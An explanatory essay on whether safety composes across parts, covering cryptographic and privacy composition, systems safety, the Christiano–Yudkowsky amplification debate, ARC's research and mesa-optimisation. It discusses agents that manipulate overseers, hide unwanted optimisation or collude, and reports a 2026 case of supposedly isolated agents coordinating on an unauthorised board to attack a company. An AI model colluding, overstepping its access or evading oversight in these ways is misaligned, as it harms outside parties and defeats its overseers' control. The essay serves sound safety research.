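Cryptographers had the same trouble with protocols, the fixed exchanges of messages by which computers agree on keys or prove their identity. Early definitions of security covered only a single run of a protocol in isolation. A well-known chess trick shows why that is not enough. A novice plays two grandmasters by post, as White against one and Black against the other, and uses each grandmaster's moves against the other. Either grandmaster would easily win a single game against the novice, but by playing both at once the novice is sure to win one game or draw both.

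*Universally Composable Security* (Canetti, 2001) starts from an older idea, the ideal process, in which all the parties hand their inputs to a completely trustworthy party, who works out the results and gives each party its own. A real protocol is secure if an attacker can do no more damage to it than to this ideal process. An earlier definition by Canetti tested this with an "environment", which stands for everything outside the protocol. The environment chose the inputs, waited until the run had finished, and then guessed from the outputs whether it had faced the real protocol or the ideal process. If no environment could do noticeably better than chance, the protocol passed. But some natural protocols pass this test and become insecure when even two copies run at the same time under a coordinated attack.

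In the 2001 definition, the environment can exchange information with the attacker after every message. This lets the environment stand in for any other protocol that might be running at the same time. Canetti proved that a protocol that passes this stricter test remains secure in any surroundings, even beside an unlimited number of other protocols. Security is harder to prove under this definition because the proof can no longer use a standard technique in which the imagined attacker rewinds the environment and tries again.

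Canetti's theorem is the strongest of these results and in one respect the most convenient, because engineers can analyse a component alone and then use it anywhere. To do this, they need an exact description of the ideal and a comparison that holds in every possible environment.

### Guarantees that add up and errors that multiply

The guarantee of differential privacy weakens with each use, but at a known rate. Suppose the bakery publishes statistics about its customers' orders, with random noise added. The method is ε-differentially private if adding or removing any one customer's record changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε. At ε = 0.1 that factor is about 1.105, so an outsider can learn very little from the publication about whether a particular customer is in the data. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) is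 the standard account.

If the bakery publishes k such statistics, the basic composition theorem gives a total of kε. A hundred uses at ε = 0.1 come to 10. As Adam Smith (2025), in *Advanced Composition*, explains, that is the best possible general bound if the guarantee must hold without exception. A better one is available to anyone who accepts a small probability δ, which is roughly the chance that the privacy loss exceeds the stated limit. *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2018) credits this advanced theorem to Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan. When each use is exactly ε-private, the total is

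ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

With k = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, the first term is about 4.80 and the second about 1.05, so the total is about 5.9. With these values of ε and δ, the basic bound is lower than the advanced bound for up to 28 uses. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2015), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, later found the exact rate of loss, which holds for every method and which some methods reach.

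Even the smaller total gives a weak guarantee. A total of 5.9 allows a probability to change by a factor of about 350, and a total of 10 allows a factor of about 22,000. To keep the total at 1 over a hundred uses under the basic bound, the bakery would have to add enough noise to lower each ε to 0.01. Developers can plan for this because they know the budget in advance.

These theorems hold even if someone chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers, but they require every use to draw fresh noise. The exclusive-or example isn't a counterexample, because its two components share a key. That is why they reveal everything together even though each has an ε of exactly zero.

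Errors needn't add up so gently. Suppose fifty components form a chain, and each one multiplies the error it receives by a factor g and then adds an error e of its own. After n components the total is

e(gⁿ − 1)/(g − 1)

or simply ne if g = 1.

| Factor g | After 10 components | After 50 components | After 100 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5e | 9.9e | 10e |
| 1 | 10e | 50e | 100e |
| 1.1 | 16e | 1,164e | 137,796e |

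Suppose each component is a stop on a very long delivery round, and e is the one minute of delay that each stop adds. If the timetable has enough slack to absorb a tenth of any delay at each stop, the van is never more than ten minutes late. If every delay instead pushes the van into heavier traffic and grows by a tenth at each stop, the van is more than nineteen hours late by the fiftieth stop. Each stop adds one minute in both cases, so testing each stop with the van arriving on time would not reveal the difference. A tester would have to send the van in late and check whether the delay shrinks or grows.

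Christiano's hope for corrigibility amounts to claiming that g is below 1, since he expected a corrigible agent to want its errors corrected and so to pass on smaller ones. Treating g as constant is a simplification, though. A driver may be able to make up a ten-minute delay but not an hour's, because by then the shop has closed. In such a system, small errors shrink and large ones grow, and measuring small errors doesn't show at what size errors start to grow.

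### Leveson's case for looking at the whole

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that safety is not a property of individual parts. *Engineering a Safer World*, her book on accidents in complex systems, distinguishes safety from reliability, the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time. A chemical plant can reliably make chemicals while releasing toxic ones into the surrounding area. Human operators who ignore the prescribed procedure are unreliable, but some have prevented accidents by doing so.

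Leveson's main example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. The lander's legs had sensors to detect touchdown. When the legs unfolded during the descent, the sensors produced spurious signals, as expected. The engineers who wrote the software had been told that such signals meant the craft had landed, so their program shut down the engines and the lander fell. Both the legs and the software had met their requirements. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, as opposed to a component failure, and argues that more reliable parts would not have prevented it.

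Lecture slides from MIT (2009) trace the flaw to the step from system requirements to software requirements. At the system level, engineers wanted the software to start sampling the sensors before the lander entered the atmosphere, to keep the processor load constant. They also wanted it to ignore the readings until the lander was 12 metres above the surface.

The cause of the Mars Polar Lander's loss is less certain than the book suggests. The official account is the JPL Special Review Board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000). According to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, the board found compelling evidence that the engines shut down early, but no flight data confirm it, and the board could not rule out other causes, such as a bad landing site or a loss of control. The design flaw existed even if something else destroyed the craft first.

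Abadi and Lamport's scheme might have caught the error. The software assumed that a signal from the legs meant a landing, but the legs did not guarantee this, so the scheme's second requirement fails. On that reading, the accident shows only that someone left an assumption out of the specification. Leveson's point is still good, because somebody would have had to think about the legs, software and engines together to know that the assumption was worth writing down. Engineers can check the parts separately once they have the right contracts, but finding those contracts requires studying the whole system.

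Engineers can do that work without foreseeing every accident. *Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026) argues that thorough hazard analysis can prevent whole classes of accidents, and that removing a hazard or loosening the connections between parts usually helps more than adding backup components. For the bakery, an interlock that stopped the planner from sending any loaded van over Mill Bridge would remove the hazard without anyone having to list the ways the planner could get the time wrong.

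### Which conditions an AI component could meet

Most attempts to write contracts for learned components have followed the assume-guarantee pattern. *ScenicProver* (2025) writes each component's assumption and guarantee as formulas about how a run unfolds over time, such as "this object never slows down". Since a learned component may fail any interesting guarantee on some runs, the framework uses the probability that a random run satisfies the contract. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) claims in its title that safe deployment of language-model agents requires probabilistic contracts like these.

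Such probabilities can be combined. If twelve components each satisfy their contracts in 99% of runs, all twelve do so together in at least 88% of runs, whether or not their failures are related. But the 99% must refer to the runs that the finished system will produce. The bakery's travel-time model might be accurate on 99% of ordinary trips, and the route search would still pick out the trips whose times the model underestimates. A smaller problem is that a run counts as satisfying the contract when the assumption fails, so a high score may partly reflect broken assumptions.

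Another approach limits the agent's actions without changing the model. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes ContrAgent, which checks the sequence of an agent's tool calls against a contract. In one example, the agent must issue refunds only up to an authorised limit, assuming that a separate policy service supplies valid information about that limit. Both the assumption and the guarantee can be written as "never" claims, so the contract could meet Abadi and Lamport's condition. A requirement that the agent eventually answer every refund request is harder to enforce. However long a customer has waited, the agent might still reply, so no finite record can prove a violation.

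*CONTINUITY* (2026) gives five conditions that together are enough for safe composition in pipelines of agents. One is that an earlier component or the starting point must establish every guarantee that the next component relies on. Another is that no component may gain authority without a separately authenticated grant. Data from an untrusted source also stays marked as untrusted until a valid release clears it for a particular use. A limit on authority composes well because a sequence of steps can't increase authority if none of the individual steps can.

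These contracts are attractive because they do not require the model to be aligned, but that is also why they cover so little. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) acknowledges that a record may show an agent's payment stayed within budget when the service it paid has charged extra fees that the record omits. Keeping the contract makes the system safe only if the records match what actually happened, and the people who deploy the system have to establish that separately for the host computer, the access controls and the outside services.

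The other conditions are harder to meet. The results on secrecy favour designs without feedback, but an agent that reads the result of one action before choosing the next is a feedback loop, and so is a model that developers retrain on its own decisions. Differential privacy relies on a worst-case bound for each part and fresh randomness at each use. Developers can measure how often a language model misbehaves on test prompts, but that average may be far from the worst case. Copies of one model also share their weights, as the two components in the exclusive-or example shared a key, so their mistakes are likely to coincide.

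Canetti's condition requires an exact ideal to compare the component with. A proof checker has one, since each step either follows from the rules or doesn't. For an aligned assistant, the natural candidate is whatever its overseer would decide after careful thought, and distillation is an attempt to match that. Developers can compare the trained agent with its overseer on the inputs they try, but by Canetti's standard the agent would fail if any environment, including a hostile one that adapted to each of its answers, could distinguish the two.

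## Whether a group of aligned agents is aligned

In iterated amplification, the amplification step combines H with many copies of A[t]. The safety argument depends on the combined system being benign if H and the copies are. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI disputed this in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018), which includes Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky said he couldn't find a single version of the scheme in which everything worked at once, because Christiano's answer to any one objection seemed to make some other difficulty worse. He acknowledged that he might have misunderstood the scheme. Christiano replied that the difficulties were all legitimate, but thought rival approaches would face them too.

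### Good people operating a Turing machine

Yudkowsky's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent's alignment acts only on what the agent understands.
2. A large group of agents can work out something that no member understands.
3. So the members' good intentions need not reach what the group does.

Yudkowsky illustrates the idea that a group can understand more than its members with a thought experiment from the philosopher John Searle. A man who speaks only English sits in a room and follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. The rules are so good that people who pass in questions in Chinese get sensible answers back. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Yudkowsky thinks the room as a whole can understand Chinese, even though the man can't. The man's lack of understanding then doesn't carry over to the whole, and Yudkowsky sees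 no reason to expect alignment to carry over any better. If the room orders dinner, the man's taste in food doesn't affect the order, because he doesn't know which symbols are about food.

His other example replaces the man with a crowd of good and moral people who carry out the rules of a Turing machine by hand. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer, with a tape of symbols and a fixed table of rules about what to write next and where to move. Given enough tape and time, a suitable one can run any program. If the program is an unaligned AI, the people's goodness makes no difference to what it does. Yudkowsky argues that letting each person write a different symbol from the one the rules call for wouldn't help. Someone looking at a 0 on the tape can't tell whether the calculation will do good or harm, so changing the 0 would only damage the calculation at random.

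Christiano had described a similar arrangement to Yudkowsky, in which people who live for a single day route questions to one another's phone numbers and nobody has the whole picture. Yudkowsky called it a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy" and reports that Christiano seemed to find the term amusing and perhaps not inappropriate.

One counterexample is enough to show that a group of aligned agents isn't always aligned, and Yudkowsky expected Christiano to agree. Yudkowsky asked what narrower assumption, true of this particular scheme, would replace the assumption that such a group is always aligned.

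Alignment may also act on what an agent doesn't understand, since a conscientious clerk who receives a page of unexplained symbols can ask what they are for and stop work until someone answers. But if every member of a group insists on an explanation, the group can do only work that its members understand. It might still be faster than one person and cover more material, but it would lose the kind of capability that Yudkowsky was asking about.

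### Inventing an optimisation method in one day

Christiano had challenged Yudkowsky to name a task that Christiano's scheme couldn't do. Yudkowsky proposed a group of agents who know only concrete arithmetic at first. Each runs for at most one day in total and is clever enough to understand algebra by the end of it. He asked how such a group could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks.

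Training a network means adjusting its parameters θ to reduce an error f(θ). The gradient, ∇f, shows how the error responds to a small change in each parameter. The Hessian is a table of second derivatives, which show how the gradient itself changes. For a network with a million parameters, the table has a million million entries. Hessian-free methods avoid writing it out, because they need only its effect in a chosen direction v. They can estimate that effect from two gradients, using a small number ε:

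(∇f(θ + εv) − ∇f(θ)) / ε

Yudkowsky chose Hessian-free optimisation because it has no simple human metaphor. People can get some grasp of second derivatives by thinking about acceleration, but he thought no metaphor would let someone without calculus use this method in an engineering design. If the group invents it anyway, the understanding must be outside its members, who would be like an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine. The members also couldn't judge whether the group was using the method for good or evil.

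Humans don't live long enough to discover everything either. Civilisation advances because people write things down, but a textbook helps only a reader who has time to finish it. As Yudkowsky understood the scheme, the one-day limit came from training, because developers couldn't collect enough labelled examples if each one took a month of somebody's work. He agreed that a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano could do nice things, but he was much less hopeful about the realistic version. He thought it would start with agents less intelligent than an average human, and he wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 and one day to live would ever invent fire or the wheel.

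The length of an agent's life is one of the settings that Yudkowsky thought couldn't all be right at once. A longer life lets members understand more of what the group is doing, but makes each training example require more resources.

They also disagreed about AlphaGo, which Christiano had offered as a model of amplification. Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo's alignment comes from a precise formal test at the end of the search. He contrasted this with a hypothetical network that plays Go somewhat better the longer it runs. Developers train a second network to jump straight to the state the first would reach after a hundred steps, let the new network run for two hundred more, and repeat the process. No outside test checks whether the moves are improving, so if the original network would eventually stop improving, the chain does too.

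Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a human think for an arbitrarily long time. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expected even humans with little time each to converge eventually on good enough answers. In response to the Hessian-free challenge, he suggested an experiment on a different task, because inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018. He thought amplification could do things that looked even harder to him, though he didn't know whether Yudkowsky would find them harder.

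### Christiano's reply about optimisation pressure

Christiano denied that he was relying on a general claim about aligned parts. "Unalignment isn't a thing that magically happens", he wrote, and said that it results from specific optimisation pressures. His plan was to build weak agents that do no problematic optimisation internally, join them in a way that adds capability without adding such optimisation, and then repeat the process. The premise he needs therefore covers the joining as well as the parts:

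no problematic optimisation in the parts, and none introduced by joining them ⟹ none in the whole

Suppose the bakery owner wants the cheapest of 1,048,576 possible rotas for the drivers. A knockout tournament finds it in 1,048,575 comparisons, each made by a separate agent that receives two costs and passes on the smaller. No agent sees a driver's name, and choosing the smaller of two numbers is about as harmless as a task can be. But the winning rota is cheap because it gives one driver every early shift and no breaks.

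Yudkowsky's argument fits this case, because the agents understood too little to act on their good intentions. Christiano's reply also fits, because somebody caused the harm by arranging the agents' comparisons into a contest that picked one rota out of a million on cost alone. If the same agents had converted each cost from pounds to euros instead, they would have understood just as little, but no driver would have suffered. The members' ignorance leaves a group unable to guard against a bad result, but something else still has to cause it.

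As an example of such a push, Yudkowsky suggested that a large enough group might in effect run a genetic algorithm, trying many variants and keeping the ones its own members approved of most. He expected the result to manipulate the members, since people with an IQ of 90 and one day to live are not secure systems. Christiano agreed that aligned agents can implement unaligned optimisation, and said amplification works only if it can improve capability without doing that. He thought their real disagreement was over whether people can decompose cognitive work this way, and hoped to settle it with tests on simple tasks where their intuitions differed.

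### Can anyone check the joining?

In the rota example, anyone who reads the instructions can see the contest, because the owner fixed the arrangement in advance. In amplification, H and the copies decide as they go which questions to ask and what to do with the answers, so a contest can appear without anyone planning it. If H asks a hundred copies for a summary and keeps the one that seems most convincing, H has selected for being convincing. If H does this at every stage of a long project, the selection pressure may become strong.

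It's also unclear what a checker should look for, because the owner wants a cheap rota and so welcomes some optimisation for cost. Christiano listed the need to better understand which forms of optimisation cause trouble as one of the difficulties with his approach. His premise is more specific than "a group of aligned agents is aligned", but nobody can establish that a given way of joining agents satisfies it until someone says what makes optimisation problematic.

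Inspecting the group's output has a different weakness, which Yudkowsky called the "X-and-only-X" problem. It's easy to confirm that a program solves a Rubik's Cube by running it, but much harder to confirm that nothing optimised the program for some further purpose, such as making the computer's memory send out mobile-phone signals. Similarly, it's much easier to confirm that a group of agents did its task than that joining the agents introduced no other optimisation.

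Christiano proposed two tools for this problem. The first is informed oversight, in which a smarter agent examines a weaker agent's actions with some insight into how the weaker agent thinks. The second is a set of techniques for finding situations in which an agent is especially likely to behave badly, or for showing that it won't. He considered both hard and saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic about either, but said he would be largely convinced that he was doomed if either were proved impossible.

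Informed oversight is better suited to distillation than to amplification. When developers distil A[t+1], they can use the larger system, Amplify(H, A[t]), as the smarter overseer. But at that point they have no smarter, trusted system to oversee Amplify(H, A[t]). Developers who check the new agent this way are therefore assuming that the group was benign, which is the claim in dispute.

Another possibility is to check each step of the reasoning and trust the whole if every step passes. In a later exchange, Yudkowsky argued that this is the same problem as building an aligned AI, because anyone who could recognise which local properties of thoughts add up to alignment and intelligence could build such a system directly. He added that much of what makes people intelligent isn't in words. A person who can talk about Go but can't learn from playing it lacks something essential, so the checker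 would also have to judge steps like acquiring a feel for the game.

The equivalence seems too strong, since checking is often easier than creating. Many people can follow each line of a proof they could never have found. But they can do this because mathematics has rules for what counts as a valid line, and a checker of thoughts would need comparable rules for alignment.

If a method of joining agents worked, developers might not have to examine every new group from scratch. Christiano compared his aim to writing a cryptographic library. Programmers expect problems at first, but once the library works, they can keep it secure against faster computers by raising a security parameter. He put the chance that AI alignment is like this at more than one in three, and thought Yudkowsky would put it below one in ten. These personal estimates explain why Christiano, unlike Yudkowsky, was willing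 to rely on tests with small systems.

### How finely to divide the work

The argument resumed in 2025, when the safety researcher Josh Clymer argued in *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* that human researchers should concentrate on safely replacing themselves with AI systems, instead of trying to align superintelligence directly. One of his strategies is an iterated hand-off, in which developers build a trustworthy system, M₁, which builds a more capable M₂, and so on. Like Christiano, he argues by induction that safety will last. He says that agents that are safe at the start, and not merely pretending to be, will try to remain safe and will check one another for signs of drift.

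Yudkowsky asked what simple principle would let people come to trust an AI's arguments about alignment if they can't tell good ones from bad. Clymer answered with a sequence of simulations of Yudkowsky. Developers train an AI that faithfully simulates three months of his work. That AI creates a simulation of six months of his work, which creates one of twelve, and so on until a simulation covers decades. To make the first jump, many three-month copies might together produce what a six-month copy would. Clymer bet that ten three-month copies could also verify that the six-month copy was as competent as it should be. No copy would face conditions very different from those it was used to, and faithful copies would watch for accumulating errors.

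Twelve doublings would turn three months into 1,024 years, so the scheme needs few hand-offs. Its success depends largely on whether even one hand-off can work.

Another commenter compared the scheme to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on. Clymer accepted the comparison, but with "creating" in place of "controlling". He agreed that the humans at the start couldn't restrain the agents at the end, who would be fully capable of doing something else. He hoped that trustworthiness would survive each step.

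A commenter called the use of many short-lived copies "blatantly not viable-in-general, in both theory and practice". The theoretical objection is that some computations need many steps in sequence, and extra agents can't replace those steps without exponential resources. With exponential resources, two rounds are always enough. In the first round, each agent looks for one pattern in the input, and in the second, one agent reports whether any of them found its pattern. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of forty switches are on. The two-round method needs about 550 billion agents in the first round, one for each pattern with an odd number on. Forty agents working in sequence can do it if each looks at one switch and tells the next whether the count so far is odd or even.

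That relay works because a single word holds everything the next agent needs. The commenter added that many computations presumably can't be done through such a narrow channel, even if the copies work one after another. Research may be one of them, because after three months on a problem a person has hunches and half-remembered failures as well as results, and may not know which the next person will need.

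We can get around both limits by giving each copy a trivial task, such as imitating one logic gate, the part of a circuit that combines a couple of bits into one. Any digital computation can be done this way. But the commenter observed that combining "safe" or "aligned" things doesn't in general produce a safe thing, and the copies are in the same position as the good people operating the Turing machine. The copies could be given larger tasks instead, but the work may not divide that way.

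These are two extremes, and the argument doesn't rule out every size of piece between them. "Read these five pages and say whether the author answers the objection" is small enough to hand to someone else and large enough for that person to understand and refuse. Some computations resist division, but that doesn't show that safety research is one of them. Still, anyone who relies on dividing the work has to find a suitable size of piece for every important part of the task. If one of those parts can't be divided into suitable pieces, either the group can't do it or its members do it without understanding it.

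Clymer agreed that dividing the work this way was probably very suboptimal, and said he had described it to illustrate how safety could survive several hand-offs if the models weren't seriously misaligned. He expected developers to train agents smarter than themselves, mostly on tasks with checkable answers, with some fine-tuning at the end on tasks that are harder to judge. He expected later systems to find better methods. The commenter asked why success on checkable tasks should justify trust on uncheckable ones. Clymer answered that developers could train agents to imitate the way people improve their views over time, and then let them work for much longer than people could. Safety would then depend more on how the agents are trained than on how they are combined.

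Another comment in the same discussion is relevant to groups, although its example is one person. A kind and well-behaved musician takes charge of difficult economic decisions and makes terrible ones. The musician's niceness is real, but being nice takes several skills, and someone can have those that a musician's everyday life requires without those that governing requires. Clymer replied that developers must show separately that the agents are as skilled as top human experts. Clymer also said that agents who follow instructions needn't solve new moral problems, at least when the stakes are high.

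Joining a group can change an agent's job in the same way. An agent that summarises documents well for a human reader may do badly when its readers are a thousand other agents that act on every summary at once. The comment also expressed doubt that agents could catch one another's moral errors by noticing disagreements, because two good reasoners can disagree about a moral question without either having made a mistake.

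### Pieces that cannot conspire

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded and which has no connection with ARC Prize, works on a related problem. It wants to analyse a trained model's internal computation to predict how often the model would cause a catastrophe, without waiting for bad behaviour to appear in tests. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's personal account of this work, describes the task as breaking a big, frightening object into pieces "that can't conspire against you".

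An extremely bad way to do this, according to the post, is to inspect a network neuron by neuron and declare it honest because no neuron is deceptive. This fails because a single neuron can't be deceptive. Deception, like all cognition, is in the way the components interact. According to the post, each piece must therefore be benign by itself and unable to coordinate with the others towards a bad outcome. Nobody can test directly for an inability to conspire, so the post suggests requiring the pieces to be simple and independent as a workable substitute. A neuron responds to its inputs in a simple way, but its response isn't independent of what the other neurons do.

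An example from number theory shows how much independence contributes. Let λ(i) be +1 if the whole number i has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. Thus λ(10) = +1, because 10 = 2 × 5, and λ(12) = −1, because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3. The aim is to estimate the average of λ over all the numbers up to 2³⁰, which is a little over a billion:

S = (1/2³⁰) Σ λ(i)

Suppose a random sample of 1,000 numbers contains 520 with λ = +1 and 480 with λ = −1. Ordinary sampling divides the sum, 40, by 1,000 and estimates S as 0.04. This assumes that the numbers outside the sample resemble those inside it. ARC's method instead presumes that +1 and −1 are equally common and that knowing the value for one number doesn't help predict the value for another. It therefore estimates λ as zero for every number outside the sample, and its estimate for S is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

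If the values behave like independent coin tosses, the true S will typically be about 0.00003 away from zero, because the average of 2³⁰ tosses has a standard deviation of 1/√(2³⁰). If every pair of values instead has a correlation of just 0.01, the standard deviation rises to about 0.1, more than three thousand times as much. Each term is as small and harmless as before, but a tendency to agree that is too weak to notice between any two of them is enough to produce a large total.

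Nobody has proved the independence assumption for λ, although according to the post it would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, which is also unproved. ARC grants that such an estimate could perform terribly. It holds that if the presumption of independence fails, there is some structural reason, which anyone who finds it can add to the estimate. ARC admits that many of its ideas about how to find and describe such structure are half-baked, and that it doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. It says that continued failure would be a huge red flag.

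Independence in this sense also depends on what the observer knows. ARC calls two facts subjectively uncorrelated if learning one wouldn't lead a clever gambler with limited computing power to change the odds on the other. A conspiracy that the gambler can't detect would pass this test. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble any program so thoroughly that no efficient observer could learn more from the code than from running it. If a model's workings were that well hidden in its parameters, studying the finished model would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record structure as it forms. The same reasoning suggests that overseers of a group of agents should watch how the group organises itself, because the finished arrangement may not reveal where an unwanted aim came from.

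A test that compares only two quantities at a time can also miss a dependence among three. In the earlier example, one component publishes s ⊕ k and another publishes k. If the secret bit s is a fair coin toss, any two of s, k and s ⊕ k are independent, yet the two published bits together reveal s. This matters for a property like secrecy, where a bad outcome can depend on a particular combination of pieces, but not for the standard deviation of an average, which depends only on the correlations between pairs.

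ARC's condition does identify what is missing from Yudkowsky's example, which is independence. The people operating the Turing machine have simple jobs, but they aren't independent, because each reads symbols that others wrote. But they need the tape that connects them to compute anything together. Amplification has the same difficulty, since H uses one copy's answer to decide what to ask another. Independence helps an analyst add up separate contributions to an estimate, but it's hard to impose on agents who have to build on one another's work.

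It's easier to ask for among agents who only check that work. Suppose each of Clymer's ten copies would miss one fault in ten. If their mistakes were independent, all ten would miss the same fault once in ten billion cases. But suppose there is one fault in a hundred that every copy misses because they all had the same training. Then all ten miss about one fault in a hundred, and adding more copies hardly helps. Clymer suggested using a diverse population of simulations, likely to break in slightly different ways, so that each could notice the others' failures. He also proposed rewarding agents for exposing misaligned colleagues, but noted that this works only if the agents' goals are uncorrelated. Otherwise an agent might gain as much as its colleague from the plan it was supposed to expose.

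### Evidence from groups of people and AI agents

Christiano's suggested experiment was practical because people can stand in for the agents. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, studied this approach under the name "factored cognition", which means solving a hard problem by dividing it into small tasks for workers who each see only part of it. The commenter who raised the division-of-work dilemma in *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* cited Ought as practical evidence, saying that it had tried roughly this experiment years earlier and that "it did not work at all".

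That verdict comes from a forum comment that gives no design or figures, so it is weak evidence. Even if it's right, it supports only one side of the dilemma. A group's failure to solve a problem shows that the work was hard to divide, at least for those people and that method, but not that well-meaning members can produce a harmful result. Success would be equally limited evidence, because a group could solve every problem it received and still be unsafe.

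Testing whether safety survives requires comparing agents working alone with the same agents working together. The comparison also has to allow for numbers. Suppose an agent working alone does something harmful in one task out of a thousand. If a hundred such agents each do one task and don't influence one another, at least one of them will do something harmful in about 9.5% of runs:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

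A result near 9.5% would therefore reflect only the members' ordinary failure rate and the number of members. A result of 30% would suggest that something about the group was causing more failures, and one of 2% would suggest that the members were catching one another's mistakes. The solo tests must also use the kind of input that agents receive inside the group. An agent that behaves well with requests from people may behave differently with requests from other agents, and if the solo tests used only human requests, that difference would look like an effect of the grouping.

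In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation broke into an outside company, Hugging Face. The next month, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. A safety argument that assumes independent agents is therefore risky, because a developer can believe that agents are separate when they aren't.

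It doesn't test whether a group of safe agents is safe, because such a test has to start with agents already shown to be safe individually. About 58% of the agents took part in the attack, but that figure means little unless we know how many would have attacked alone. If hardly any would have, the message board is the likely cause, but if most would have, the way they came together explains little about the attack.

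## Learned components and what passes through training

Christiano's induction starts from agents that are safe on their own, so it needs a standard that one trained model can meet. Christiano told Dai that the model should be benign or corrigible, but didn't explain why Dai's standard, that the model be well understood and well behaved, was too low.

A likely reason is that "well behaved" describes what a component has done so far. That is enough for a printed table of travel times, because anyone can read every entry. But nobody yet understands a large neural network well enough to know what it will do with an untried input. If someone did, Dai's standard would be high enough, and probably harder to meet than Christiano's. Being benign is a substitute for complete understanding, but training can't check for it directly.

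### What a training score leaves out

Training adjusts a model to raise a score, so it selects only for what affects the score. This makes Yudkowsky's X-and-only-X problem hard to solve by training. If X is solving a Rubik's Cube and Y is secretly sending phone signals, a program that does both gets the same score as one that does only X. Developers could penalize phone signals, but only if they had thought of that possibility. A less careful team can ignore the problem and start training at once. Yudkowsky thought that such difficulties could together add two years to the careful team's work.

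Christiano described the problem differently in his replies in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. Reinforcement learning that rewards X optimises the agent only for X, but one way to get a lot of X is to produce an agent that optimises for Y. That agent's actions will serve both X and Y. On this view, the agent pursues Y with its full ability, so Y is more than a stray defect.

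Yudkowsky thought that exact imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid the problem, because the copy would have only that person's properties. With an inexact copy, the risk depends on how it differs from the person. A copy that is just like the person but slightly less intelligent would be very unlikely to hide a transmitter in a cube solver, while one that merely passes for human in conversation could hide anything that a human can't detect. Exact imitation is also harder than superior performance. For example, it is harder to build a Go program whose play a scholar couldn't tell from a particular old master's than to build one that beats him. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation wasn't plausible and said that his approach didn't rely on it.

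Solving the problem by comparing a model with real people would also take a lot of human work. Yudkowsky considered a dishonest predictor of human answers that moves only a millionth of its probability from real answers to harmful ones. Each real answer then raises the odds of an honest predictor over the dishonest one by a factor of about 1.000001. After a million answers the odds are still only about 2.7 to 1, and it takes about seven million to reach 1,000 to 1. Each answer takes somebody a day of thinking. Christiano guessed that a better method would need only a fixed number of answers for each bad predictor. But he had already become pessimistic about comparing large collections of predictors, and he considered even a tenfold slowdown "almost totally doomed".

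Christiano relied instead on informed oversight and work on worst-case behaviour. To give the overseer some insight into the weaker agent, developers could have the agent share its weights with a second model that explains the agent's reasoning. The overseer might then notice that a cube solver writes to memory in a pattern that has nothing to do with cubes. Informed oversight deals with actions the agent has already proposed, while work on worst-case behaviour, which could include studying the agent's internals, deals with actions it hasn't proposed yet.

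Neither part has to make the distilled copy competent. Christiano expected imperfect copies to "mess up all over the place", and amplification would have to make up for their mistakes.

### A search inside the learned model

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a precise description of an agent that optimises for Y while training rewards X. In the paper, a system is an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. A training algorithm is an optimiser because it searches through possible settings of a network's parameters. If the network it finds also runs a search, that network is a "mesa-optimiser".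 The programmers choose the training objective but don't directly choose the objective of the inner search.

Suppose developers train an agent in mazes and reward it for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the second agent skilfully navigates to a red object instead of a door. It can still navigate, but it doesn't pursue the intended objective. This makes it more dangerous than a model that becomes confused in unfamiliar surroundings.

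Hubinger and colleagues used a simple model to explain why training might produce such a search. Let P be the total optimisation that training can apply, measured in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Let N be the number of different situations, each of which needs its own policy. If the finished network does x bits of searching in each situation, and it costs f(x) bits of training to produce a network that can do this, the optimisation available in each situation is

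(P − f(x))/N + x

Training has to spread its remaining effort over all N situations, while the network can apply its whole search to the one it is in. Suppose P = 100 and f(x) = x², a function chosen only for illustration. The best x is then 1 for two situations, 5 for ten, and 10 (the maximum P allows) for twenty or more. In this model, varied tasks therefore favour networks that do their own searching. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that the model makes many questionable assumptions.

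This complicates Christiano's list of ingredients, because a component labelled "learning" may already contain a search. A safe version of learning has to make that inner search safe before anyone connects a separate search algorithm.

Hubinger and colleagues suggested that developers could supply the search and train the network only to estimate the objective. Learning its own search would then improve the network's performance less. Training would also reward accurate estimates directly, even where an inaccurate estimate would have led to a good action. The bakery's assistant has this design, with a separate travel-time model and route search. But the training data don't determine the learned objective in unfamiliar situations, and a strong search can find flaws in that objective.

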